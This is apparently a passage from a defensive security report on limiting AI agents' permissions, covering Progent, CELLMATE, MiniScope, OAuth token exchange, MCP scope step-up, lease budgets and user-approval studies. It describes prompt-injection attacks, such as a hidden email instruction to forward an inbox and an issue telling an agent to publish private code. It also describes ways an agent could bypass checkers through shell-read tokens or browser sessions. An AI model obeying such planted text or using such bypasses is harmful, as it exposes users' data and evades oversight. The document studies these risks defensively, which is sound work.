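*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines the policy more precisely. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the details of the call. For example, a rule might let an agent send Slack messages to only one person, which is narrower than Slack's own scopes. A rule also specifies whether Progent responds to a blocked call by stopping the agent, asking the user, or returning an error so that the agent can try another way. Rules that forbid a call take priority over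 rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A company can add fixed rules that apply to every task and that the policy for a single task cannot override. If it forbids sending customer data outside the firm, for example, it does not have to rely on a model to apply that rule to each request.

### Changing the policy during a task

A policy written at the start may need to change as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email titled "TODOs for the week". At first, the policy lets the agent search only for that email. The instructions are to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent now needs to read other emails, look up the account and send a Slack message.

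Progent uses a language model to propose a new policy. It then compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a set of logical conditions has a solution. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy P allows, and A(P′) is the set that the new policy P′ allows, the change is safe to make automatically when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent can change an agent's policy without approval if the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. For example, adding access to Slack is an expansion, but once the agent has found the user's Slack name, Progent can limit messages to that account without asking anyone.

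One of the emails the agent summarises contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. If this misleads the model that writes the policies, the model may propose adding permission to send email. The solver will classify that as an expansion too, so the permission cannot take effect without approval.

As a further precaution, Progent splits each policy update into two steps. A model first decides whether the policy might need to change, based on the user's request and the tool call but not the call's result. If so, a model reads the result and writes a new policy. This reduces how often an attacker's text can reach the policy-writing step, but for a task such as carrying out instructions in an email, the model still has to read the email, which may contain such text.

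### What Progent's tests measured

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated attacks. In the May 2026 revision of their paper, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% succeeded with it. On Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. Both the agent and the policy writer used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

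In these main tests, Progent automatically approved every expansion, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The solver was therefore not blocking anything. The results measure how well the model wrote policies and resisted the attackers' text, but provide little evidence about the guarantee that permissions cannot grow without approval.

The researchers tested that part separately on AgentDojo. With the first policy fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, so most of the improvement came from the policy written before the agent had read anything. Among the fully automatic settings, letting the policy narrow but never expand gave the best protection. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. However, the researchers assumed this person knew about security and would reject a malicious email address, so the result shows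 what an ideal reviewer could achieve.

Expansions made up only 6% of all policy updates on AgentDojo, which suggests that a user would see fewer prompts than if they had to approve every change. But the researchers had already allowed the agent to use non-sensitive, read-only tools without adding them to each task's policy. A stricter system would probably have needed more expansions.

The researchers also tried attacks aimed at the policy writer, such as hidden instructions to allow every tool, but these raised the attack success rate only slightly. On Agent Security Bench, most successful attacks used a tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one. The policy writer had no other information about which tool to trust, and Shi and colleagues think a person would struggle with the same choice.

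How much Progent helps also depends on the model. When the agent used Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% succeeded with it. The drop from 39.9% to 1.0% would therefore overstate Progent's benefit for agents that use newer models.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its protection depends on correct policies, and because an attacker's text in a tool result could lead it to loosen them. Progent's revised version requires approval to expand a policy, which addresses the second problem only if the approver is willing to refuse some expansions. Approval cannot correct an initial policy that was already too broad.

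### Predicting permissions from a task and company rules

In a company, people often give agents written tasks, and the company already knows which department each task comes from. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a system that uses this information to choose permissions before the agent starts work.

The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

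- The department's general limits include the permission.
- A classifier, a model that reads the task description, predicts that the task needs it.
- No company rule forbids it in combination with the agent's other permissions.

Noyan used 600 tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Each task was labeled with the permissions it needed, out of 15 that included reading a database and sending email outside the company. Noyan trained a classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a fairly small language model that a company can run on its own computers. For comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same job after seeing six examples.

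The classifier scores each permission, and the system can require a higher score for riskier ones. In the main comparison, RoBERTa gave 23% of tasks at least one permission they did not need and left 21% without at least one they needed. Claude Haiku gave more tasks an unnecessary permission (42%) but left fewer without a necessary one (11%).

To measure exposure, Noyan assigned each permission one to three points according to its risk, for a total of 31 points across all 15 permissions. The department limits alone removed 27.9% of these points, and adding the classifier brought the reduction to 84.4%. Most companies would not give an agent every permission, so a fairer comparison is with an agent that already follows its department's limits. The classifier removed 78.3% of that agent's points.

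These percentages count every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. What remained is a more useful measure. At Noyan's recommended settings, the classifier alone left an average of 4.9 points per task, of which about 0.5 came from unnecessary permissions. There was little excess left to remove, but the combined system left 23% of tasks without a permission they needed.

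Before running the tests, Noyan decided that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they need, and that at least 90% of its grants should be correct, averaged across permissions. None of the settings met both conditions. The exact error rates are uncertain because there were only 100 test tasks, all from one fictional company, but 23% is well above the 10% limit.

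### Where the predictions failed

Permission to read a database accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants. Noyan argues that this permission is too broad for any classifier to handle well, because it covers both harmless data and confidential records. Splitting it by the data's sensitivity would allow more precise choices. That seems right for the unnecessary grants, but it is less clear that finer categories would help with the missing permissions, which were spread almost evenly over 12 of the 15 types.

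Noyan did reduce both kinds of error by replacing the classifier's decision about outside email with a fixed list of cases in which such email was allowed. The share of tasks missing a permission fell from 21% to 18%, and the remaining grants became more accurate. Companies may not need a model to decide on permissions that have clear rules.

The rules against dangerous combinations of permissions made no difference while the RoBERTa classifier was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair at the recommended settings. To test whether the rules would help if an attacker bypassed the classifier, Noyan removed it and applied the rules to the department limits. Exposure fell by 11.5 to 13.6% in three departments, but the rules also blocked 6 to 31% of the legitimate tasks there.

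The worst result was in data and analytics, where the rules blocked 28 of 90 tasks. One rule removed web access from any agent that could read uploaded files. Every department's limits included reading uploaded files, so agents lost web access even for tasks that didn't involve them. The rule was reasonable for a task that used both permissions, but applying it to everything a department might do blocked ordinary tasks.

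The classifier can also grant too much access if an attacker tampers with the task description, as Noyan acknowledges. For example, an employee might copy a customer's complaint into a task, and the complaint might say that solving the problem requires access to the whole customer database. The classifier may then predict that the agent needs this access.

Conseca and Progent have the same weakness when the user's request includes someone else's text. Progent assumes that the request is harmless. Zhu and colleagues do not trust everything in the request, because users may paste in text from emails or web pages. Separating the instructions from pasted text would help, but a user who writes "do what this customer asks" makes the customer's text part of the task.

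### How often estimates of a task's needs are wrong

If an agent's permissions are too narrow, it may be unable to finish its task. It then has to ask for more, or it may look for another way to do the job, and users notice this immediately. If the permissions are too broad, the task works normally, and nobody may notice the extra ones until an attacker or a careless agent uses them. Developers who rely on user complaints will therefore hear much more about missing permissions than about unnecessary ones.

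Noyan argues that a security system should be strict with high-risk permissions and more generous with low-risk ones. In tests with the strictest settings, RoBERTa's unnecessary permissions averaged 0.42 points per task, but 27% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. With the loosest settings, the average excess rose to 0.97 points and the share of tasks lacking a needed permission fell to 16%. Claude Haiku could reduce that share to 10%, but with an average excess of 2.88 points.

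Parkinson and colleagues note that estimates of a task's needs can be too broad or too narrow, citing *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) as evidence. CELLMATE controls agents that use a web browser. Because a click can do almost anything, the system checks the messages the browser sends to websites rather than the clicks. Website developers write a set of permissions in advance, such as viewing a shopping cart or placing an order below a certain price. A language model then reads the user's request and selects the permissions required for it.

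The researchers tested three models on 209 shopping, travel and software tasks. Two people had labelled each task with the smallest set of permissions needed to complete it, and each model had to choose exactly that set. GPT-5.1 was wrong on eight tasks (3.8%), Gemini 2.5 Pro on five (2.4%) and Claude Opus 4.5 on two (1.0%).

The paper gives examples of the errors but does not report how many were too broad or too narrow. In one case, a user wanted to create a board on a shopping site and then rename it, but the model only gave the agent permission to create it. In another, a user wanted to add a sofa costing less than $300 to a wishlist. The model granted permission to add items to the shopping cart instead, apparently because that permission had a price limit. The permissions were both too narrow and too broad, since the agent could not use the wishlist but could change the cart. Models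 also sometimes allowed optional actions, such as extra settings when creating a software repository.

These error rates are much lower than Noyan's, but the two studies measured different things. CELLMATE's models chose from descriptions written for a particular website, and the researchers had rewritten the tasks to make them clear and realistic. Noyan's classifier had to apply 15 general permissions to the work of a whole company. The studies also used different models. Neither used requests from people's everyday use of an agent, which are probably less clear than CELLMATE's tasks.

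The models were also better at choosing the right permissions than at filling in their details. For 32 shopping tasks that needed a detail such as a price limit, they got both right in 81 to 97% of cases. A common mistake was omitting a detail the request only implied. When a user asked to add a hair dryer to the cart and then change the quantity to three, models often left out the initial quantity.

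A correct price limit may still allow more than the user wants. Meng and colleagues point out that an agent allowed to place an order below $50 could place two orders of $49 each. If the user wanted one order, the smallest permission is for a single purchase below $50, and the system has to count purchases to enforce it. CELLMATE can do this, but someone has to recognise that the request means one purchase and set the limit.

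### Tasks whose needs emerge midway

Some requests do not contain enough information to choose permissions at the start. Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a colleague's email, and the email asks for last month's sales figures. The agent now needs permission to open a spreadsheet, which it could not have worked out from the user's request alone.

One response is to let the agent open any file it might need from the start. This avoids interruptions but brings back the problem with install-time lists. Progent's tests used a limited version of this approach, allowing non-sensitive reading in advance and controlling other actions more closely. For the sales figures, even reading is sensitive, because the agent could include the wrong spreadsheet in its reply.

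CELLMATE grants no permissions when a request is unclear. If a user asks the agent to buy a coffee maker without naming a website, the system rejects the request. It also rejects a request to follow the commands on a web page, since the user has not said what those commands are. This is safe, but users have to be more specific, and sometimes they use an agent to find out what needs doing.

Progent and MiniScope start with the permissions the agent appears to need and allow more later. When the agent revises its plan, MiniScope works out the smallest set again and requests only the extra scopes. Parkinson and colleagues propose that the agent's owner set a limit in advance. Within that limit, the agent could obtain more permissions as the task develops. They have not yet tested how well this works.

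A legitimate request and an attack can reach the agent in the same way. The request for sales figures might come from a colleague or from someone pretending to be one, and in both cases the agent reads an email and then asks for access to a spreadsheet. Progent's solver can prove that the new policy allows more than the old one, but it cannot determine whether the user would want to share the figures.

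## Time limits, revocation and checks on each action

Once a user or a piece of software has chosen the permissions for a task, separate software has to store the agent's credentials, check each call against the permissions and withdraw those permissions when the task ends. The agent cannot do this itself, because hidden text in an email might cause it to ignore the limits.

### One call through MiniScope

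Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to an email. When the conversation starts, the agent registers with MiniScope and receives a session token that identifies the conversation. MiniScope makes a temporary copy of the user's saved permissions and links it to the token. The user then approves reading and sending for this session, and MiniScope adds both permissions to the copy.

The agent now makes a call to read the message and attaches its session token. MiniScope's permission checker intercepts the call before it reaches Gmail and looks up the permissions linked to the token. Because they include reading, MiniScope attaches the user's real Gmail credential and forwards the call. Gmail's response goes back to the agent. If the agent tries to delete the message, the checker finds no permission for that, stops the call and returns an error. When the conversation ends, MiniScope discards the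 temporary copy.

The agent never sees the real credential. Zhu and colleagues explain that otherwise a malicious agent could submit a harmless plan, collect the credential once the user approved the plan, and then use it for something else. The session token does not work at Gmail, so the agent still has to go through the checker.

The researchers implemented the checker as a short piece of code wrapped around each tool. A tool may have a different name from the service's method, or may use several methods, so MiniScope also keeps a list of the methods each tool uses.

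MiniScope guarantees that every call it lets through is within the permissions in force at that moment. The guarantee holds even if an attacker controls the model and has planted text in the user's accounts. But it assumes that the service works as documented (for example, that a method for reading mail does not delete it). MiniScope must also be secure, because the credentials it stores may allow far more than any one session does.

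### How long a grant lasts

When an agent needs a new permission, MiniScope offers the user four choices, which Zhu and colleagues adapted from phones.

| MiniScope's choice | How long it lasts | Closest equivalent on Android |
|---|---|---|
| **Allow once** | The current operation | Android 17's location button |
| **Allow this session** | Until the conversation ends | "Only this time", which lasts until the app leaves the foreground |
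| **Always allow** | Until the user removes it | An ordinary runtime permission |
| **Don't allow** | No access | Refusing the prompt |

Android's "Only this time" is closer to MiniScope's session option than to "Allow once", despite its name. An app with one-time camera access can take many pictures while it stays open, whereas "Allow once" covers a single operation.

A session can also last much longer for an agent than for a phone app. People leave an app many times a day, but they may continue the same conversation with an agent for a week. If a user allows deletion for the session on Monday to clear out newsletters, the agent can still delete mail on Wednesday. A task-scoped permission would end when the newsletters were gone, but software would have to recognise that the task was finished. "Allow once" avoids this problem, but the user has to answer another prompt for the next operation.

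The user can withdraw an "Always allow" grant by editing MiniScope's stored permissions, much as phone users do in their settings. Android also resets the permissions of apps people have stopped using, but Zhu and colleagues do not describe anything similar for MiniScope.

### Temporary credentials at online services

The credential that MiniScope stores can itself be permanent. Services can limit how long a stolen credential works by issuing ones that expire. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of GitHub, where a registered app can obtain tokens that last one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.

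An agent's permission can continue after its access token expires. A service may also issue a refresh token, which lets the agent's software obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. Each access token might last an hour while the agent's access continues for months. Short-lived tokens therefore protect well against theft, but poorly against an agent that misuses access it can keep renewing.

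For just-in-time permission, the service has to issue the token only when an action needs it, after checking the user, the company's rules and the proposed call. Surapani and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the agent needs a credential to request one. They suggest giving the agent an identity credential that proves which program is making the request but grants no access, and then a separate credential for each approved action.

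OAuth, the standard that most connectors use, has extensions that help with this. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program can trade one token for another. The new token can either let the agent impersonate the user or show that the agent is acting for the user. API Evangelist's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* explains that the second kind records the user and the agent separately.

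In the email example, the agent's software could exchange the user's token and its own for one that names both the user and the agent. The mail service could then log that the agent sent the reply. It could also block the agent from deleting mail while still letting the user do so, which is impossible if the service can't tell them apart. However, the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegation across different kinds of token.

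Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, replace a general scope with structured details of a particular transaction. Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope such as "email.send" does not specify the recipient, the content or when the task ends. A richer request could cover deleting one named message. An agent clearing out newsletters could not then delete a message from the user's bank, even though its task involved deleting messages.

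This only works if the mail service can interpret the details and enforce them. Someone also has to turn "clear out my old newsletters" into a list of messages, and MiniScope and Progent have the same problem when choosing permissions. Surapani and colleagues conclude that the token's format is a smaller obstacle than connecting a request in ordinary language, and the chain of decisions the agent makes from it, to something a service can enforce.

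### Adding scopes during a task

The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added a standard way for an agent to request more access in the middle of a task (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and the July 2026 revision refined it.

In the examples in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a file service first asks for the scope "files:read". When the agent later tries to change a file, the service rejects the call and names the missing scope, "files:write". The agent's software then has the user approve the added scope, obtains a new token and tries again. As with a runtime prompt on a phone, the request comes when the agent needs the permission.

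The new token covers both reading and writing. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the agent's software should combine the missing scope with all the scopes it requested before, so that it keeps the access it needs for other operations. The procedure includes no step for giving a scope back, so an agent that reads, then writes, then shares a file will finish with all three permissions. Permissions build up the same way in Yu and colleagues' three-step example.

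Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, presents the rule as support for long-running tasks that need more access as they go. This aim is reasonable, because an agent that lost read access whenever it gained write access would keep interrupting the user to get it back. But the rule prevents this by letting old permissions accumulate.

WorkOS, a company that sells login software, describes a possible consequence. A user connects a server and grants an administrator scope. Three hours later, the agent calls a tool that deletes a production database. The token is valid and the scope covers the call, so the deletion goes ahead. The protocol has a standard way for a server to report a missing scope, but WorkOS says it has no standard way for a server to require that a person confirm a call the token already permits.

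The first request can also be too broad. If a server does not specify the scopes it needs, the agent's software requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the Model Context Protocol, that list should contain only the minimum scopes for basic use, but if a server publishes all its scopes there, the user would see something very like an install-time list.

Software has been slow to support the procedure. In a February 2026 bug report, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a user of the code editor Cursor described having to log out and repeat the whole consent process to add one scope. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a test in which a software company gave each tool its own scope and used an official example program as the client. The company had expected adding scopes to be a solved problem but found it was not. These are isolated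 reports, and the products may have changed since. Without working support for adding scopes, developers have a strong reason to request every scope at the start.

### Leases and budgets

Parkinson and colleagues propose a system in which extra permissions expire by default and become more expensive the more the agent holds. They call it elastic least privilege. It has five main parts:

- **Baseline:** the permissions the agent always has.
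- **Envelope:** the most the agent can obtain unless its owner changes the policy.
- **Ceiling:** operations and combinations of permissions that the agent can never have, including the combination in Meta's Rule of Two.
- **Lease:** a temporary grant with a fixed expiry time.
- **Budget:** a supply of units that leases use up and that refills over time.

Software called the issuer hands out the credentials and enforces these limits from outside the model. It gives more powerful permissions shorter leases:

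maximum lease = L / w(x)

Here w(x) is the power of permission x, and L is a fixed length of time. The researchers suggest a power of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. If L is 60 minutes, an agent can hold a read permission for up to 60 minutes and a write permission for up to 20. An administrative permission, if the owner allows it, lasts less than seven minutes.

While the agent holds temporary permissions, it pays for them by the minute:

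cost per minute = s × Σ h(g) · w(g), adding over every temporary grant g

The symbols have these meanings:

- **w(g)** is the power of the permission in grant g.
- **h(g)** starts at 1 and is higher if the agent has made other requests recently.
- **s** rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. Under the Rule of Two, it is 1.5 when the session has one of the three risky properties and 3 when it has two. The issuer refuses anything that would add the third.

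The researchers illustrate this with a coding agent that must fix a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline lets it read public issues, which strangers can write, so the session already has one risky property. Reading the code therefore uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second risky property, which doubles the multiplier to 3. Reading and writing together would use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units per minute.

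The agent reads the code for six minutes to find the fault. It then requests write access, which brings the cost to about 14 units per minute because this is its second request in a short time. Six minutes later, it delivers the repair and gives up both permissions. The total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units, with six minutes of write access. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 20 × 12 = 240 units, with 20 minutes of write access.

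The comparison combines the effects of two good habits, returning permissions promptly and reading before asking to write. The agent that asks for everything at the start also keeps its permissions for eight minutes after the repair would have been finished. If it gave them up after 12 minutes, its total would be 144 units. Returning permissions promptly therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the reduction.

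The 93 and 240 units come from a short simulation in which the researchers chose both the costs and the agent's behaviour. They describe it as an illustration, not an experimental result. Nobody has tested whether a real model would respond to these costs. It might ignore them, or save units by leaving the task unfinished. In the ToolPrivBench tests, fixed cost labels on tools had only a limited effect. Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing visible costs alone with visible costs plus an enforced budget, to find out whether the information or the limit changes the agent's behaviour.

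The issuer would enforce the limits even if the model ignored how many units it was using. In the example, the budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units per minute. An agent that starts with a full budget can therefore use at most 600 + 60 × 5 = 900 units in the first hour unless the owner adds more.

The researchers also simulate an attack in which a public issue contains instructions for the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private repository per minute, and each request uses more of its budget than the last. It gains access to eight repositories but doesn't have enough budget left for a ninth. The issuer then sends the owner a single request covering 22 repositories, which should look odd when the agent is supposed to be summarising issues. The budget runs out about ten minutes later, and the agent loses access to all eight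 repositories.

By then, it has already held private code for 11 to 18 minutes per repository. The ceiling prevents publication because the issuer blocks any session with both private data and strangers' text from writing to a public repository. The budget only limits how much the agent can collect. An attacker could also deliberately use up the budget and stop the agent from doing legitimate work.

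If an agent leases the same permission in task after task, the system can suggest that the owner add it to the baseline. This would reduce repeated requests, but it would also make a temporary permission permanent. The owner therefore makes the decision, and an organisation can forbid some permissions from becoming permanent.

### What expiry cannot undo

Ending a permission stops the agent's next call but does not reverse the previous one. Even with a 20-minute lease, an agent can send a confidential file in the first few seconds. Parkinson and colleagues recommend that if misuse of a permission could not be undone, the system should either forbid the permission or require approval for each use. Leases make more sense for reversible changes, such as edits to a file whose earlier versions are saved.

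Withdrawing a permission early also takes time. MiniScope checks every call, so it can block the next one once the permission is gone from the session. When an online service accepts a token directly, the withdrawal has to reach every computer that checks tokens. Some may have stored an earlier approval, and requests already in progress will finish, so the agent can go slightly over its budget limit during the delay. Parkinson and colleagues have not measured this delay, and say that a working version would need to measure it.

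Someone also has to notice when a permission should end. One obvious time is when the task ends, but Surapani and colleagues list others, including a leaked credential, a detected prompt injection and a change of model. They also warn that an agent's access can grow without a new grant. For example, a user might approve an agent to read a calendar, and its supplier might later add a payment tool. Surapani and colleagues argue that such a change should require fresh approval.

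Revoking an agent's permission also doesn't erase what it has already read, just as a phone app's developer can keep contacts the app uploaded before the user withdrew permission.

This is why Parkinson and colleagues make restrictions last for the whole session, even after the permissions have ended. In their simulated attack, the agent tries to publish again about 15 minutes after losing access to its private repositories. A checker that looked only at the agent's current permissions would allow it. Their issuer refuses because the agent had access to private data earlier in the session.

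The agent cannot avoid the restriction by opening a new session or passing the work to a second agent. The issuer creates a session only when the owner starts a task, and any agent that the first one starts inherits the restriction. But the restriction can fail if the agent keeps notes from one conversation to the next, because it could carry private data into a session that has no record of it. The issuer also cannot track data that the agent has passed to an unrelated person or program.

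Persistent restrictions block some legitimate work, such as moving code from a private repository to a public one in a session that also contains text from strangers. Starting a new session does not help if it needs the same access. The owner would have to approve an exception, or a trusted process would have to clean the material and pass it to a separate session. Both options bring back some of the interruptions that automatic limits were meant to remove.

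### Actions that bypass the checker

A permission checker controls only the actions that pass through it, so every way the agent can act has to go through the issuer, including any tool that holds its own credentials. Parkinson and colleagues call this condition "coverage soundness" and consider it the most demanding of their assumptions.

Coding agents often break this condition because they can use a shell, a program that runs typed commands. MiniScope might block a deletion through the Gmail tool, but if a file on the computer contains a Gmail token, an agent with a shell could read it and delete the email through Gmail directly. An agent that can control the browser could open the mailbox where the user is already signed in and delete the email there. MiniScope would not record either deletion.

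The Model Context Protocol closes one such route between online services. Its *Security Best Practices* says a tool server must reject any token not issued for it. One reason is that an agent's software could otherwise use the same token directly with the service behind the tool server and avoid the tool server's checks and logs.

Tools that run on the user's own computer are harder to control. The Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules do not cover the usual way of connecting to them, in which the tool takes its credentials from the computer it runs on. The protocol's guidance warns that these local tools may have direct access to the user's system. For example, an attacker could hide a harmful command in the instructions for starting a tool, and the computer would run it before the agent made any calls. Surapani and colleagues cite research that found that such tools often run with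 broad access to the computer.

A sandbox can block these other routes. It is an environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, including through any commands the program runs. If the sandbox excludes the Gmail token file and the browser's saved logins, the agent cannot use them from the shell. A sandbox can also reduce the number of approval prompts, because its limits do not depend on the user's answers.

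A company can also enforce network limits outside the agent's computer by sending all outgoing traffic through a proxy, a server that blocks forbidden addresses. The protocol's guidance recommends using a proxy to stop a malicious tool server from directing an agent's software to the company's internal systems. A proxy that allows only approved addresses would also make it harder for an agent to send stolen data to an attacker.

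A sandbox's limits are usually too coarse to replace a permission checker. Sending a message and deleting one both connect to the same mail service, so a sandbox that allows the first will normally allow the second. The sandbox can block other ways of reaching the mailbox, so that the permission checker controls what the agent may do there.

Agents that control a browser or a whole screen are harder to check, because a click can trigger almost any action. Zhu and colleagues leave these agents to future work. They believe MiniScope could be extended to them with a suitable hierarchy of permissions, but online services' scopes do not describe clicks. CELLMATE avoids this problem by checking the messages a browser sends instead of the agent's clicks.

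Permission checks cover much more on a phone. Apps have to go through system services, so the operating system can check nearly every sensitive request. There are gaps, such as the Settings app that switched on GPS tracking for other apps. The accessibility permission opens a much larger one, because an agent that has it can act through other apps' screens.

On a desktop computer, a program usually starts with access to most of the user's files, and someone has to restrict it afterwards. An agent may also use several online services in one task, each with its own scopes, tokens and revocation delays. Unless someone routes all of the agent's actions through one checker, no single system covers everything the agent can do.

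## What users do when an agent asks for approval

A permission checker can enforce a decision, but it often has to get that decision from the user. With the emailed request for sales figures, for example, the user may be the only one who knows whether the sender should have them. The protection then depends on how the user answers the approval prompt.

Approval prompts matter more with agents than with phone apps because an agent may need many pieces of personal data for a single task. A messaging app might ask for the camera, microphone and contacts, usually once each. An agent booking a flight may need the user's name, date of birth, travel dates, passport details and credit card. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither phone model works well for agents, because an install-time list comes too early and a prompt for each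 item would interrupt the work the user wanted to hand over.

An agent may also ask for approval when the user has not been following its work. Someone who presses the record button in a voice-memo app is looking at the phone and knows why the app needs the microphone, but an agent's prompt may concern the eighth step of a task when the user did not watch the first seven. Refusing may leave the task unfinished. Parkinson and colleagues point out that granting an agent narrow access shifts the burden to users, who are likely to approve broad increases in access to get on with the job.

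Similar complaints came up before language-model agents. *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants* (Malkin, Wagner and Egelman, 2022) studied a voice assistant that asks permission for the information it is about to use. Wu and colleagues report that people in that research wanted control but disliked frequent prompts and preferred software to handle most of the decisions.

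Current products tend to ask for approval either very often or very rarely. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked the user to approve every action that had a permission setting. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail without asking. OpenAI's settings for connected apps now allow some actions without a prompt, so the finding about chat mode may already be out of date.

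### Sharing data with an imaginary assistant

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research, and excluded two whose answers were invalid. Each participant spent about 18 minutes training an imaginary assistant. They read short made-up scenarios and picked the tools and data they thought the assistant would need. They then answered yes or no to 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool, and chose whether to make each answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time.

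In five of the 20 questions, the assistant requested some data the task did not need. Every question also included a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect the wrong data.

Participants' willingness to give a permanent answer depended on the subject. The table covers only data that the tasks needed.

| Area | Always share | Never share |
|---|---|---|
| **Entertainment** | 55.6% | 2.9% |
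| **Health and fitness** | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| **Smart home** | 41.6% | 9.3% |
| **Travel** | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| **Shopping** | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| **Work and productivity** | 30.8% | 8.6% |
| **Social** | 30.4% | 8.1% |
| **Finance** | 22.2% | 16.9% |
| **All areas** | 33.8% | 10.7% |

Participants chose one of the permanent answers in 44.5% of decisions across all areas. In the other 55.5%, they chose an answer that meant being asked again next time, so many people who dislike prompts may still prefer them to a permanent commitment.

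Almost all participants sometimes shared data that a task did not need and sometimes withheld data that it did. Only 3% never over-shared, and only 8.9% never withheld needed data. Over-sharing was much more common overall, and 90% of participants did it in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw.

Participants shared data much more often when they believed the task needed it. When they wrongly thought unnecessary data was needed, they shared it in 78.2% of decisions, not far below the 88.9% for data they correctly thought was needed. When they recognised data as unnecessary, they still shared it in about 38% of decisions. Someone who controls what the user believes about a task can therefore get approval for a lot of data the task doesn't need.

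Participants were more careful with sensitive information, sometimes so careful that the task couldn't be completed. They withheld their Social Security number in 46.3% of the cases that needed it, passport information in 54.0% and a child's name in 65.1%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a made-up name could sometimes replace the child's real one, but a tax tool may have no substitute for a Social Security number. By contrast, participants shared their workspace's name in 88.9% of the cases that didn't need it, possibly because they weren't sure what it was for.

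Mistakes by the assistant also made people warier. 
When questions included only necessary data, 68% of participants chose "never share" at least once, compared with 79% when questions also included unnecessary data, even though there were far fewer questions of the second kind.

Vignettes cannot show what people do with their own data and a task they want finished. Participants had nothing to lose by refusing or agreeing. The researchers also asked about privacy concerns at the start, to make participants think about privacy, and then warned them at every question. This probably made them more cautious than usual, yet many still over-shared. But people may give an imaginary assistant a bank detail that they would keep from a real one. Eighteen minutes is also too short to show how people answer the same kind of prompt after three months.

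### What a 93% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts, according to a widely quoted figure that the personal blog tianpan.co (2026) attributes to Anthropic. The blog reports that Anthropic connected the figure with approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also cites it as an example of such fatigue.

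A high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading the requests. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and seven of them are bad. A user who reads them all and refuses those seven has an approval rate of 93%. A user who refuses seven at random has the same rate but stops only about 0.5 of the bad requests on average. Most of what a coding agent asks for is probably harmless, such as running a test the programmer expects, so attentive users would also approve most requests. Distinguishing attentive users from careless ones requires knowing which requests should have been refused.

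Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Some looked at only one part of the request, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

A third of respondents also said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher, because people were reporting their own habits. One interviewee said that checking each request defeated the purpose of a faster tool, since "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said there were too many requests to go through.

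People examine some requests more carefully than others. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, while 56.1% would never let an agent act as the computer's administrator. A programmer who approves 93% of prompts might therefore still stop to read one that would delete a folder.

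These answers describe what people believe they do, and they come from volunteers who work with software. The researchers reached many of these volunteers through their own contacts and online communities.

### Approving actions that nobody requested

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, an airport trip and follow-up work. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were part of the job and deserved approval. The other seven were open to question because they went beyond the job, for example by reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

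Participants supervised the agent in one of three ways. Some approved or refused every action. Others saw only the actions that an automated reviewer passed on to them. The rest first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The table gives the share of prompts that participants approved for each of the seven extra actions. People who wrote rules saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask".

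| Extra action | Every action approved by hand | Automated reviewer first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Call the airport to confirm the flight** | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| **Add $12 travel insurance** | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| **Permanently delete an old work timesheet** | 35% | 36% | 59% |
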